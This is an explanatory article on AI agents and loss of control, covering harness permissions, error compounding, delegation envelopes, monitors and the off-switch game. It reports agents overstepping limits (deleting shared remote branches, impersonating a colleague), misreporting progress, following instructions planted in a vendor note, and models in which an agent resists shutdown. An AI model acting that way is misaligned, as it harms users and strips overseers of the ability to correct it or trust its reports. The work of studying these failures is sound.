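# Controlled and uncontrolled autonomous action by AI agents

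## How agents act in sequence, and why autonomy is not the same as loss of control

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by using tools to run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages. Developers and companies now give agents work that takes dozens or hundreds of such actions, and often nobody watches the individual steps. Much of this is ordinary delegation, in which a person or organisation, the principal, deliberately gives the agent a task and the authority to choose the steps. Sometimes an agent does something its principal never authorised, or carries on in a way that nobody can check or halt, which people call a loss of control. Researchers, lawyers and developers draw the line between the two in different places, so the same event can count as delegation under one criterion and loss of control under another.

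### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in software called a harness, which gives the model information, runs the actions it requests and returns the results. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which an agent plans how to make progress, acts with the available tools, observes the outcome and starts again. The report treats this loop as the defining feature of an agent, so a model that only answers a prompt does not qualify. When the report says that an agent "plans", it means only that the agent's outputs would suggest planning if a person produced them.

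Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers building on its coding agent Claude Code, describes a session that starts with a request to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first makes a tool call, which is a single action by the agent, to run the test suite. The harness runs the tests and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then calls tools to read the source file and its test file, and on the next turn it edits the source and reruns the tests, which now pass. The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the bug is fixed, with no tool call. The user never mentioned the test file or the edit. A bigger request, such as restructuring a whole module, can chain dozens of calls in the same way. Developers can cap the number of turns or the money spent, but by default neither cap applies and the loop runs until the model responds without a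 tool call.

The model proposes tool calls, and rules in the harness determine whether they run. An operator can approve some tools in advance, ban others, and require a permission prompt for the rest, so that a human must approve each call before it runs. When the rules block a call, the model receives the refusal as the call's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists several modes. In manual mode, the agent asks the user before editing files or running shell commands. In automatic mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second model rather than the user screens most actions.

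Two features of the harness matter for governing a long run. The first is that an agent can start sub-agents, which work with a separate history and return only a summary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that a sub-agent's instructions come from the first agent but appear where a user's message would, so every task looks fully authorised to the sub-agent. The second feature is compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the harness replaces the history with a summary, which may omit detailed instructions from early on. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, explains that safety constraints are especially likely to be lost because summaries keep what is relevant to the task, and a constraint may not be relevant until the agent violates it.

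### Autonomy, capability and control

People easily confuse three questions about such a system: how much it does without help, how well it does it, and whether humans still control it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It grades autonomy by the user's role, from an operator who drives the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to an observer who mostly watches. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can do sums in the background all day without supervision, so it is highly autonomous though it can do very little. A far more capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy.

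Companies can use the same separation to decide what to permit. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a scheme at ExxonMobil that rates what an agent can do on one scale and what the company allows it to do on another. Capability limits how much the company can allow, but the company may allow a strong system much less, just as a competent employee may still need a signature. Usage data also suggest that capability alone does not determine how long agents work. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the longest stretches of work in Claude Code, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas one would expect jumps when new models arrived if new capability were the only cause.

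*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, rates agents' capability by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete at a given success rate. The tasks that models finished 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they finished half the time. An agent can therefore be capable of a long task but unreliable at a moderately long one. This is a shortfall in performance and need not involve any loss of control, as when an agent fails to fix a bug and reports the failure.

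The third question is whether humans keep control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists a strong ability to operate autonomously among the capabilities that could make a system uncontrollable. It treats the system's propensity to use that ability to undermine human control as a separate matter. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that control exists at different levels, so people can lose it at a minor level while keeping it at higher ones. Systems far short of superintelligence can cause such losses.

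People can control an autonomous agent without watching every step, by setting limits beforehand, keeping the means to interrupt it, and undoing what went wrong. At the fourth of Zheng and colleagues' five permitted levels, humans set the goals and constraints, approve no individual action, and step in for exceptions. Control at that level depends on how good the constraints are, and failures tend to come from bad design more than from bad execution. Other papers tie autonomy more closely to a loss of control. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) holds that more autonomy is possible only with less frequent and weaker outside direction or oversight. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) goes further, arguing that risk rises as user input falls, and draws the conclusion in its title. Both have a point where oversight means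 watching the steps.

Part of the disagreement is about what "autonomous" means. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls an agent autonomous only when no principal retains authority over it, and delegated otherwise. By that definition, an autonomous agent is always outside any principal's control. As Feng and colleagues use the term, an agent that works alone for hours can be autonomous even if its user can still stop it.

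Claude Code's documented design is an example of high autonomy under control. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to restructure a project's login code and update the tests, and lets it edit files without asking. The agent may read, edit and retest dozens of times without consulting the user. All the edits fall inside the project, the harness saves a copy of each file before changing it, and the user can cancel whatever is running with one key press. However, the saved copies cover only files, so the harness cannot undo a change to a remote database.

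An agent can also escape its user's control while acting with little autonomy, as in one of the examples Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log. A user told an agent "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computing cluster. The agent queried the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The request was narrow and the agent took only a few steps, but the user had not chosen which job to delete, and it could have belonged to someone else.

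### Why sequences are harder to govern than single acts

Someone who approves a task, unlike someone who approves a single act, cannot know exactly what they are approving, because the steps do not exist yet. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that a coarse-grained request leaves the recipient to break the task down, and they insist that delegation assigns authority and responsibility along with the work. Such a request therefore gives the recipient authority for steps that neither side could list at the outset, since each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

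Steps that are harmless individually can also cause damage together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 agent actions. Only two of those actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, so a reviewer who sampled steps at random would very probably have seen an agent waiting for a reply.

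Then there is the arithmetic. Call the set of actions, resources and effects that the principal has authorised the scope of the task. If each step stays in scope with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the probability that all *N* steps do so is

P(all steps in scope) = *p*^*N*

With *p* = 0.99, the chance of a clean run is about 0.61 over 50 steps and about 0.13 over 200. It drops below one half at 69 steps. A 95% chance of a clean run over 200 steps would require an error rate of roughly one step in 3,900.

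Treating lapses as independent is a simplification, and the true chance of a clean run can be much higher or lower than it implies. For runs of 50 steps that each stay in scope 99% of the time, that chance is only 0.50 if no run contains more than one lapse, but 0.99 if the lapses all fall in the same few runs. Clustering is plausible because one misreading at the start can spoil everything that follows. *The Horizon Gap* calls independent compounding a useful null model, not a confirmed law, and finds that long runs tend to either go well or go badly wrong. A principal should worry about the runs that go badly wrong, since a low average error rate can hide them.

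A model's earlier mistakes, which remain in its history, also seem to make later ones more likely, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. Based on a manual reading of failed runs, the paper estimates that something similar lay behind roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks, though it notes that judging individual steps there is subjective. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that gap may exist because hard tasks make both the first failure and the next more likely.

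Recovering from errors can make an agent more likely to survive a long run. In a toy model with invented numbers, Wang and colleagues assume that an error-free run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and that a run with an error has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. Without recovery, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance per step of recovering, about six in ten survive. Recovery helps with mistakes that someone can repair, but much less with irreversible actions, whose effects are impossible or impractical to undo.

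Researchers have not settled whether an agent's risk of failure per step rises or falls as a task goes on. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a constant failure rate, which would give each agent a half-life, but in 2026 Ord concluded that the rate probably declines. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual curves of success against task length cannot settle the question, because a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same apparent decline. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Under several untestable assumptions, the results for the five frontier models in an older METR data set provide evidence against a constant or falling average risk. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained its human completion times. All of these figures concern task failure.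 An agent can complete a task by going outside its scope, or fail while staying within it, so 0.61 and 0.13 illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate any real agent's rate of overreach.

A lapse may also go unnoticed for a long time. Wang and colleagues had a language model trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to their first fault. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its first visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how common such faults are. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its pre-deployment tests had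 not captured, and restored limited access after adding monitoring of whole action sequences.

### The branch deletion

Another entry adapted from Anthropic's log illustrates the problem of delegation. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code. Programmers keep local branches on their own machines and remote ones on a server, often shared with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match their names, and issued a command to delete the matches.

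Anthropic objects that the request was vague, that deleting the branches was destructive and irreversible, and that the user may have meant only local branches. It has since built an automated check meant to block such a command. Anthropic attributes the episode to overeagerness, in which an agent understands the goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. It distinguishes this from an honest mistake, such as an agent taking a shared branch for its own. The case doesn't fit this label neatly, because Anthropic also says the deletion came from a misinterpreted instruction. In either case, the agent's motive does not determine whether the user had delegated the deletion.

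The commands alone also do not show whether the user lost control. If the user had written "delete every remote branch that nobody has touched for a year", the agent might have issued exactly the same commands, and few people would call that a loss of control. There are five main proposals for what, outside the action sequence, makes the difference. On the first, the deletion was delegated if the user had given the agent authority to remove remote branches. On the second, control depends on whether the user could have foreseen, stopped or reversed the deletion. On the third, the agent was under control only if its behaviour tracked human reasons and intentions, so that a sign of a colleague still working on a branch would have changed what it did. Fourth, lawyers tend to ask who is responsible for the deletion and whether the law treats it as the user's own act. The fifth proposal reserves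 "loss of control" for harm above some threshold and treats the loss of a few branches as an ordinary software accident.

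## Control as acting within granted authority

On the first proposal, an agent is under control as long as every action it takes falls within its scope, however little the principal watches. Organisations already work this way. A company may let employees book travel below a cost limit without approving each ticket, and nobody thinks it has lost control of them. Armesto and Kolb (2026) observe in *Toward a Science of Intent* that institutions delegate authority by approving rules rather than individual actions, and argue that agents need the same arrangement.

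Watching an agent does not authorise its actions. A user who saw the agent delete the shared branches but reacted too slowly to stop it would not have authorised the deletion. On this proposal, the same delete command can be delegation after one request and overreach after another, depending on what the user granted. It also gives no reason to suspect a long unattended run merely because it is long. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* classes a self-driving car as delegated if the owner sets the destination and can override the trip, even though the car drives without help. The classification depends on the owner's mandate. A mandate is a record of the goal, scope, duration, acceptable risk and constraints, which the principal creates and can revoke.

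### The authorised set

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, give the view a formal definition. Let *s* be the state of the agent's environment, *a* the action the agent executes, Auth(*s*) the set of actions that the operator has authorised in that state, and Δ(*s*, *a*) the resulting change in the externally observable state. A run shows a loss of control if, at some step,

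*a* ∉ Auth(*s*) and Δ(*s*, *a*) ≠ ∅

and no safeguard interrupts the change.

The authorised set depends on the state, so the same command can be authorised at one time and not at another. In one of the study's simulated tasks, an agent may prepare to roll a production system back to an earlier version, but may carry out the rollback only once the release owner approves. In another, the agent must not publish a software release after someone has ordered a stop.

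The actions an agent is authorised to take also differ from those it can technically execute. An agent with the password to a shared server can delete files there whether or not anyone has said it may, and overreach is possible whenever an agent can do something it isn't authorised to do. Authority does not depend on what the agent has in its history, so a prohibition still applies after compaction drops it, and breaking it is still a loss of control. A run in which the agent considers a forbidden action but does not take it is not a loss of control.

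The definition assumes that the set of authorised actions is already specified. This works in a simulation, where the researchers write a policy for each task in advance that determines whether each action is authorised. But a user who types "clean up old branches" hasn't written such a policy.

### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb propose a way to construct the set. Their delegation envelope is the region of actions that a principal has authorised in advance, and an action belongs to it only if it meets four conditions at once:

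- Semantic: the action serves the task that the principal actually set.
- Evidentiary: it rests on sources that the principal accepts.
- Procedural: it follows a permitted method.
- Institutional: the agent's role carries the authority for it.

The agent may act alone within its granted authority. If an action is at the limit of that authority, the agent must ask. If an action is beyond the limit, the agent must escalate to someone with the authority or abstain.

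The running example is a request to rebook a trip because a vendor moved a meeting. To meet the semantic condition, the new itinerary must get the right traveller there before the new start time. The evidence must come from the current booking, the current travel policy and airline data less than 15 minutes old. The method includes checking the policy before searching for flights and releasing any fare hold if escalation fails. The institutional condition limits the agent to domestic trips in the same cabin with a fare increase below a declared cap. Within these limits, the agent may hold a fare and draft a notification. It asks about an increase close to the cap, and it may not buy a ticket outside the limits or change an international itinerary without approval. A cheap and punctual itinerary based on an outdated travel policy would fall outside the agent's authority, even if the traveller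 liked it.

Taken literally, the four conditions only sort actions into inside and outside, with no boundary region where the agent should ask. The paper's second version helps with this. An agent usually has to infer from ordinary language and incomplete records whether the conditions hold, so the second version works with probabilities. An action *a* belongs to the envelope if

P(all four conditions hold for *a*) ≥ α(*R*(*a*))

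where *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises.

Suppose an agent tidying a code repository is 90% confident that it is authorised to edit a file, and equally confident that it is authorised to delete a remote branch. If the threshold is 80% for editing a file and 99% for deleting a remote branch, the agent may edit the file but must ask before deleting the branch.

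Armesto and Kolb do not give values for the thresholds. One simple way to choose them is to weigh the burden a question places on the principal, *c*, against the damage from an unauthorised action, *H*. An agent with confidence *p* should then act without asking only if the expected damage, (1 − *p*)*H*, is no more than *c*, which gives a threshold of 1 − *c*/*H*. The threshold is 0.8 if the damage is five times the burden, and 0.99 if it is a hundred times. High thresholds are harder to reach than they look because all four conditions must hold. If the conditions were independent and equally likely, the agent would need to be about 94.6% sure of each to reach 0.8, and about 99.75% sure to reach 0.99.

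Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar division for access rights. They would give agents standing permissions for routine, easily reversed tasks, but would grant access for high-stakes tasks only when the agent needs it and only until the task ends.

The probabilistic version conflicts with Ying and colleagues' definition. If the agent's confidence is accurate, one in ten of the edits it makes with 90% confidence will be unauthorised, and each one that takes effect is a loss of control under their definition. A defender of the envelope could answer that a principal who sets a threshold authorises the agent to act on its best estimate, and so accepts some mistakes. That seems right for edits the user can undo. However, this answer makes the agent's authority depend partly on its own estimate, so an overconfident agent would enlarge its own envelope.

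Someone other than the agent therefore has to check how good the estimates are. In a conceptual paper without experiments, Armesto and Kolb suggest measuring both how often agents act without authority and how often they escalate actions the policy already allows. The second measure is needed because an agent that escalated everything would be safe but useless.

### Requests in ordinary language

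People rarely spell out the scope of the authority they grant. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of delegation failures from the user's side, notes that vague instructions give agents more discretion over how to carry out a task, and asks whether agents use their authority as users expect. If the instruction "clean up old branches" does not determine whether remote branches are included, there may be no fact about whether the user authorised the agent to delete them. The authority criterion would then not settle the cases that people argue about.

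Defenders can reply that an agent can ask when its scope is unclear. In one of Armesto and Kolb's examples, "Notify the customer" may mean drafting a message, sending it, logging the matter or requesting approval. They claim only to move such ambiguity to where people can inspect it, not to remove it. A blank field in a written specification can prompt the agent to ask about something it would have to guess from an ambiguous sentence.

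*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* adds a default for vague requests. An instruction such as "handle this" obliges the agent to act, but cannot extend its authority beyond the mandate. The agent should prefer the permitted behaviour that does the job adequately with the smallest footprint, which includes the changes it makes, the resources it uses, how irreversible it is and the burden it leaves behind. An agent following this rule might have listed the old branches, deleted the local copies that were safe to remove and asked about the rest.

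This reply is strongest where asking questions is easy. Armesto and Kolb concede that some norms are tacit, contested or changing, and that writing detailed specifications can make a system unusable. Courts can find that an agent had actual or apparent authority even when nobody stated it explicitly.

Scope can also be unclear because the user is not the only one whose permission matters. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes actions that a user sanctioned and that look reasonable, but that break the organisation's policy because the model cannot see the facts that determine whether they comply. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* treats an action as authorised only if every relevant authority permits it. By that rule these actions were unauthorised, though neither the user nor the agent may have had any reason to think so. The authority view therefore has to accept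 that overreach can happen without fault, which is tolerable if the purpose is to describe control and not to assign blame.

### Permitted steps, forbidden sequences

A harder problem for the view is that each step can seem to fall within scope even when the steps together do not. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to check supplier invoices and report the result to an outside auditor. Its user has ruled that the auditor may see "summary totals only". The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and puts raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The user allows the sending tool and has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but the message would give the auditor what the user ruled out.

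The problem can arise without an attacker. In an example from Armesto and Kolb, someone is allowed to draft a payment instruction and to approve payments, but the institution forbids them from doing both in one workflow. Armesto and Kolb therefore require the whole sequence, in addition to keeping each step inside its own envelope, to satisfy rules about order, separation of duties, cumulative risk, rollback and which approvals carry over.

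These cases are counterexamples to a version of the authority view that relies on a fixed list of permitted actions, but not to Ying and colleagues' version, provided that the state *s* includes the relevant history. If *s* records that the file came from raw invoice rows, sending it is not in Auth(*s*), so the sequence contains an unauthorised step.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor on this principle. For each new file, it records the origins of everything the agent read to write it, even material that didn't end up in the file. It then compares each proposed action with the user's original policy and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown, so that actions with missing records aren't assumed to be safe. In tests on email, document and procurement tasks, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the researchers used it to block actions, the rate of unsafe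 effects for one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little disruption to legitimate work.

What has already happened in a task can widen an agent's authority as well as narrow it. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), the software blocks any tool that changes data until results from the agent's tools confirm every prerequisite the policy sets for that tool, including the user's consent where required.

Even the full history of one run sometimes doesn't show whether an agent stayed within its authority. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) considers an assistant that schedules a meeting and may share when its user is free or busy, but may not let the reasons influence what it discloses. Suppose the user is free on Tuesday and Thursday and busy on Wednesday. If the Wednesday entry is an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers Tuesday. If it is a confidential interview, the assistant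 offers Thursday. Both offers are accurate and neither mentions the interview, but comparing them shows that what the assistant discloses depends on why the user is busy, which the user did not authorise it to use.

Pandey and colleagues express the restriction as a rule about pairs of runs. If two runs share a declared purpose, other ordinary inputs, and everything the purpose authorises the agent to use, the agent must disclose the same things in both. A violation requires two runs with different disclosures, so no single run can break the rule. A monitor that judges runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm will therefore detect no violations, however good its underlying model. None of the six existing guardrails they surveyed compares runs. Nine language models approved almost all the violating examples when asked to screen one action at a time, but flagged them when shown both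 runs.

This limits the authority view. The user has restricted what may influence a choice, and a set of permitted actions cannot express that restriction, even if the set depends on the run's history. A principal could block every disclosure once the agent has read the reasons, but that would also stop legitimate replies. Giving the assistant only the free and busy times would avoid the problem in this example, though other tasks may require the sensitive information. Comparing runs helps, but a language model's choices are partly random, so two different offers may be a coincidence and the evidence is only statistical. The problem may also be rare in practice. Pandey and colleagues generated their examples with a program designed to find them, and a recent model they audited, Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted every type of failure they tested.

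### Overreaching agents and failed containment

Suppose the server had rejected the agent's command to delete the branches. The agent would still have overreached by attempting something outside its scope, but under Ying and colleagues' definition nobody would have lost control, because a safeguard interrupted the change. This definition may seem too generous. An agent that attempted a forbidden deletion every day and always failed would count as controlled, but few principals would want to trust it with more access.

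Overreach is a property of the agent, whereas loss of control, on this definition, is a property of the whole system of agent, harness, safeguards and people. A hypothetical example shows why both matter. Suppose one agent attempts an unauthorised action in 10% of runs, but a safeguard stops 99% of the attempts. Another agent attempts one in 0.1% of runs and has no safeguard. Both cause an unauthorised effect in 0.1% of runs. But if the safeguard fails, the first agent's rate rises a hundredfold, to 10%, while the second agent's stays the same.

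An agent can therefore have a clean record because it behaves well, because it is well contained or because it has had no opportunity to exceed its authority. Ying and colleagues' experiments illustrate the lack of opportunity: agents that could not see their limits caused no unauthorised effects until a forbidden action became available. Blocked attempts do not show that control has already failed, but they give the principal a reason to reduce the agent's access before anything goes wrong.

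The safeguard also has to act in time. Ying and colleagues' scoring rule counts a loss of control whenever an unauthorised action has a persistent or consequential effect before any prevention or safe escalation. Cancelling the deletion after half the branches have gone is therefore too late, even though the definition alone could be read as saying that control survived because someone interrupted the change.

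### Agency loss along chains of delegation

An agent can stay within its authority at every step and still serve its principal badly. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* measures this shortfall as agency loss:

agency loss = *V*(best authorised behaviour) − *V*(actual behaviour)

Here *V* is the value of a behaviour under the mandate, judged on the best information available to an evaluator, not on the agent's own estimates. The formula applies only when the actual behaviour was authorised, so the loss is never negative. The paper scores unauthorised actions separately, as violations. Agency loss can arise when an agent misunderstands its mandate, lacks information, pursues a proxy for what the principal wanted, or does more than the task required.

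An agent can lose part of a user's meaning as soon as it translates a request into something it can act on. "Take care of my travel" might become a standing aim to monitor and book trips, a spending cap, a ban on unconfirmed bookings and a preference for punctuality, and any of these may differ from what the user meant. When one agent hands work to another, the request is translated again. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), the receiving agent sees only the instruction the first agent forwards, not the original task or the first agent's reasoning. The first agent may have broken the task up, left out sensitive context or rephrased its purpose.

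Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old local branches, and the agent tells a sub-agent to delete all branches untouched since January. Without the word "local", the instruction covers more than the user authorised, and the sub-agent has no way to tell. Tomašev and colleagues connect this risk to what organisation theorists call a zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They argue that current models comply with any request that does not trigger a hard safety rule, so a subtle misunderstanding can pass down a chain without any agent questioning it.

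Small losses also add up over several handovers. If each handover lost a hypothetical 3% of the remaining value, five would lose about 14% in total and ten about 26%. Real losses need not be equal or independent. One dropped word can cause all the damage at a single handover, and an agent that checks what the user meant can recover what an earlier agent lost.

The usual remedy is to ensure that authority never grows along the chain. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* requires the receiving agent's permissions to stay within what the delegating agent granted it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent pass on only the access that the subtask needs. In the example, the sub-agent would receive access only to the local branches, so the badly worded instruction could not affect the shared server. This prevents a broader instruction from giving the sub-agent broader access, but the sub-agent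 could still misread the instruction and, without exceeding its permissions, delete a local branch that held a week of unfinished work.

To catch misreadings, Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge requests that are technically safe but ambiguous, or to ask a human to verify them. For long delegation chains, they propose fixed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for updated authority. The human needs reliable information about what the agents have done to decide sensibly whether to renew that authority. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A may be unable to monitor C directly and may have to rely on B's signed report of C's work.

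## Control as the ability to observe, correct and stop

Under the second proposal, people control an agent as long as they can see what it is doing, change its course and halt it, whether or not they ever do so. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of AI risks, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour if it acts in unwanted ways. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has this kind of control even in a lesson where they never press it.

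The view is attractive mainly because a power to intervene covers situations nobody thought of in advance. The authority view depends on a set of authorised actions, and an instruction like "clean up old branches" may not specify one. If the user can see that the agent is about to delete branches on the server, and has time to reply "only the local ones", it matters much less that the request was vague. The power to intervene also protects users from their own mistakes, since they may authorise something and then realise it was a bad idea.

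The two views can lead to opposite conclusions about the same case. Suppose a user starts an agent on a remote machine and then loses the connection. The agent may do exactly what the user asked, and so stay within its authority, but the user can no longer stop it. Or suppose a user sees an agent start editing a file the user had put off limits. The user could cancel the edit with one key press but lets it finish out of curiosity. Under Ying and colleagues' definition, this is a loss of control, even though the user could have stopped the edit.

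Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the report, define control more broadly, as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it. The definition no longer mentions oversight, so a user who writes careful instructions and then leaves the agent unattended also has some control. However, they reserve "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A user who cannot stop an agent for ten seconds lacks control during that time, but this is not a loss of control in their sense. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models sets a lower threshold. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it covers humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and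 does not mention how hard it would be to regain that ability.

Stopping a system is the crudest way to correct it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that engineers usually use "control" to mean a feedback loop that keeps a system on course despite disturbances. *Position* (2026) calls an AI system controllable if higher-priority signals can reliably constrain, interrupt, override or redirect it while it runs, and if it works normally when nobody sends such a signal. The second condition excludes an agent that is easy to control only because it does nothing useful.

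According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), people must in practice be able to observe the activity and trace its source, have the authority to act, and be able to interrupt the relevant parts while essential functions continue. They may have some of these without the others. For example, an administrator may see files disappearing from a shared server without knowing which of a dozen agents is deleting them.

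### Supervisory control

The idea is much older than language models. The engineer Thomas Sheridan used the term supervisory control for work in which a person stops operating a process directly and supervises a machine that operates it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies his account to AI agents. Sheridan's supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine what to do, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result. With a coding agent, a user plans by deciding what code to restructure and teaches by writing instructions and setting permissions. The user then follows the run, corrects or cancels it if something goes wrong, and improves the instructions for next time.

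Only monitoring and intervention happen while the agent is working, and Baum and colleagues think agents strain these functions most. Supervisors' attention drifts, and they get used to anomalies. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. Reviewing every message before it went out would take most of the time she hoped to save, but if she only looked at overall patterns once a week, she could fail to notice a breach of confidentiality until it was too late.

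One proposed solution is to move much of the supervision to before and after the run. The supervisor would specify rules, values and escalation conditions in advance, then inspect the logs and revise the rules afterward. She would still intervene during a run, but mainly when an escalation condition was met.

This seems a sensible division of labour, though it changes what she controls. Planning and learning let her control the agent's general behaviour and future runs, but they don't let her recall a message it has just sent to a journalist. If an escalation condition doesn't cover that message, she can't correct it, even though the power to intervene was supposed to help with exactly the cases the rules didn't foresee.

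### The off-switch game

Whether people can stop an agent may depend on what the agent gains by letting them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise value for the human but is uncertain what the human values.

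Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and that switching off is worth 0. Acting directly is then worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

A perfect overseer would allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot gains 6 by deferring instead of acting, which is exactly the expected damage that the overseer prevents. In general, if π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*, the robot's incentive to defer is

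Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, the robot's incentive to let the human switch it off, Δ, is never negative. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks its proposed action could be either good or bad, because the human's decision gives it information about whether the action is worth taking.

Real overseers make mistakes. If the overseer approves bad actions at rate *e* and blocks good ones at rate *f*, deferring is worth

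7(1 − *f*) − 6*e*

With *e* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, this comes to 6.3 − 5.4 = 0.9, which is less than the robot could achieve by acting alone. This overseer approves 90% of good actions and 90% of bad ones, so approval carries no information about quality. Deferring to the overseer is equivalent to being switched off at random one time in ten. The human formally has the final say on every action, but their involvement makes the result slightly worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when an overseer's decisions are unrelated to the value of the action, deferring to them is never better than choosing the better of acting and switching off.

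The overseer doesn't need to be very good to help in this example. Deferring beats acting if 6(1 − *e*) > 7*f*, so an overseer who blocks 10% of good actions only has to catch about 12% of bad ones. But the standard rises as the agent becomes more reliable. An overseer who catches half of the bad actions and blocks 5% of the good ones raises the expected value in the original example from 1 to 3.65. If the action is good with probability 0.99, however, acting alone is worth 9.7 and deferring to the same overseer only about 9.3. With the same 0.99 probability, but a value of −500 instead of −20 for a bad action, the overseer would raise the expected value from 4.9 to about 6.9. Mediocre oversight is therefore most worth keeping where the agent is unreliable or its mistakes are very harmful.

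Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate bad oversight with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing it. In their model, a robot that is certain what the human wants has reason to defer only if the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the human communicates a preference to the robot: if the human's rationality is limited, the robot refrains from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain what the human wants. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that too much uncertainty makes a robot so deferential that it is too inefficient to be useful.

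These results depend on the robot's own uncertainty, so an overconfident robot may treat a competent adult like the toddler. The game also assumes that the human can judge the action, but in practice the agent may have read thousands of lines of code that its user has not. In a 2025 extension of the game by Garber and colleagues, such private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model human error as mostly affecting unimportant decisions, but someone who approves requests out of habit may approve an important one just as readily.

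### Corrigibility

People have the power to stop an agent only if an attempt to stop it would succeed. A user lacks that power if the agent would disable its off switch on learning that the user was about to press it. The user also lacks it if the agent would hide its mistakes, because the user would never learn that there was a reason to press the switch.

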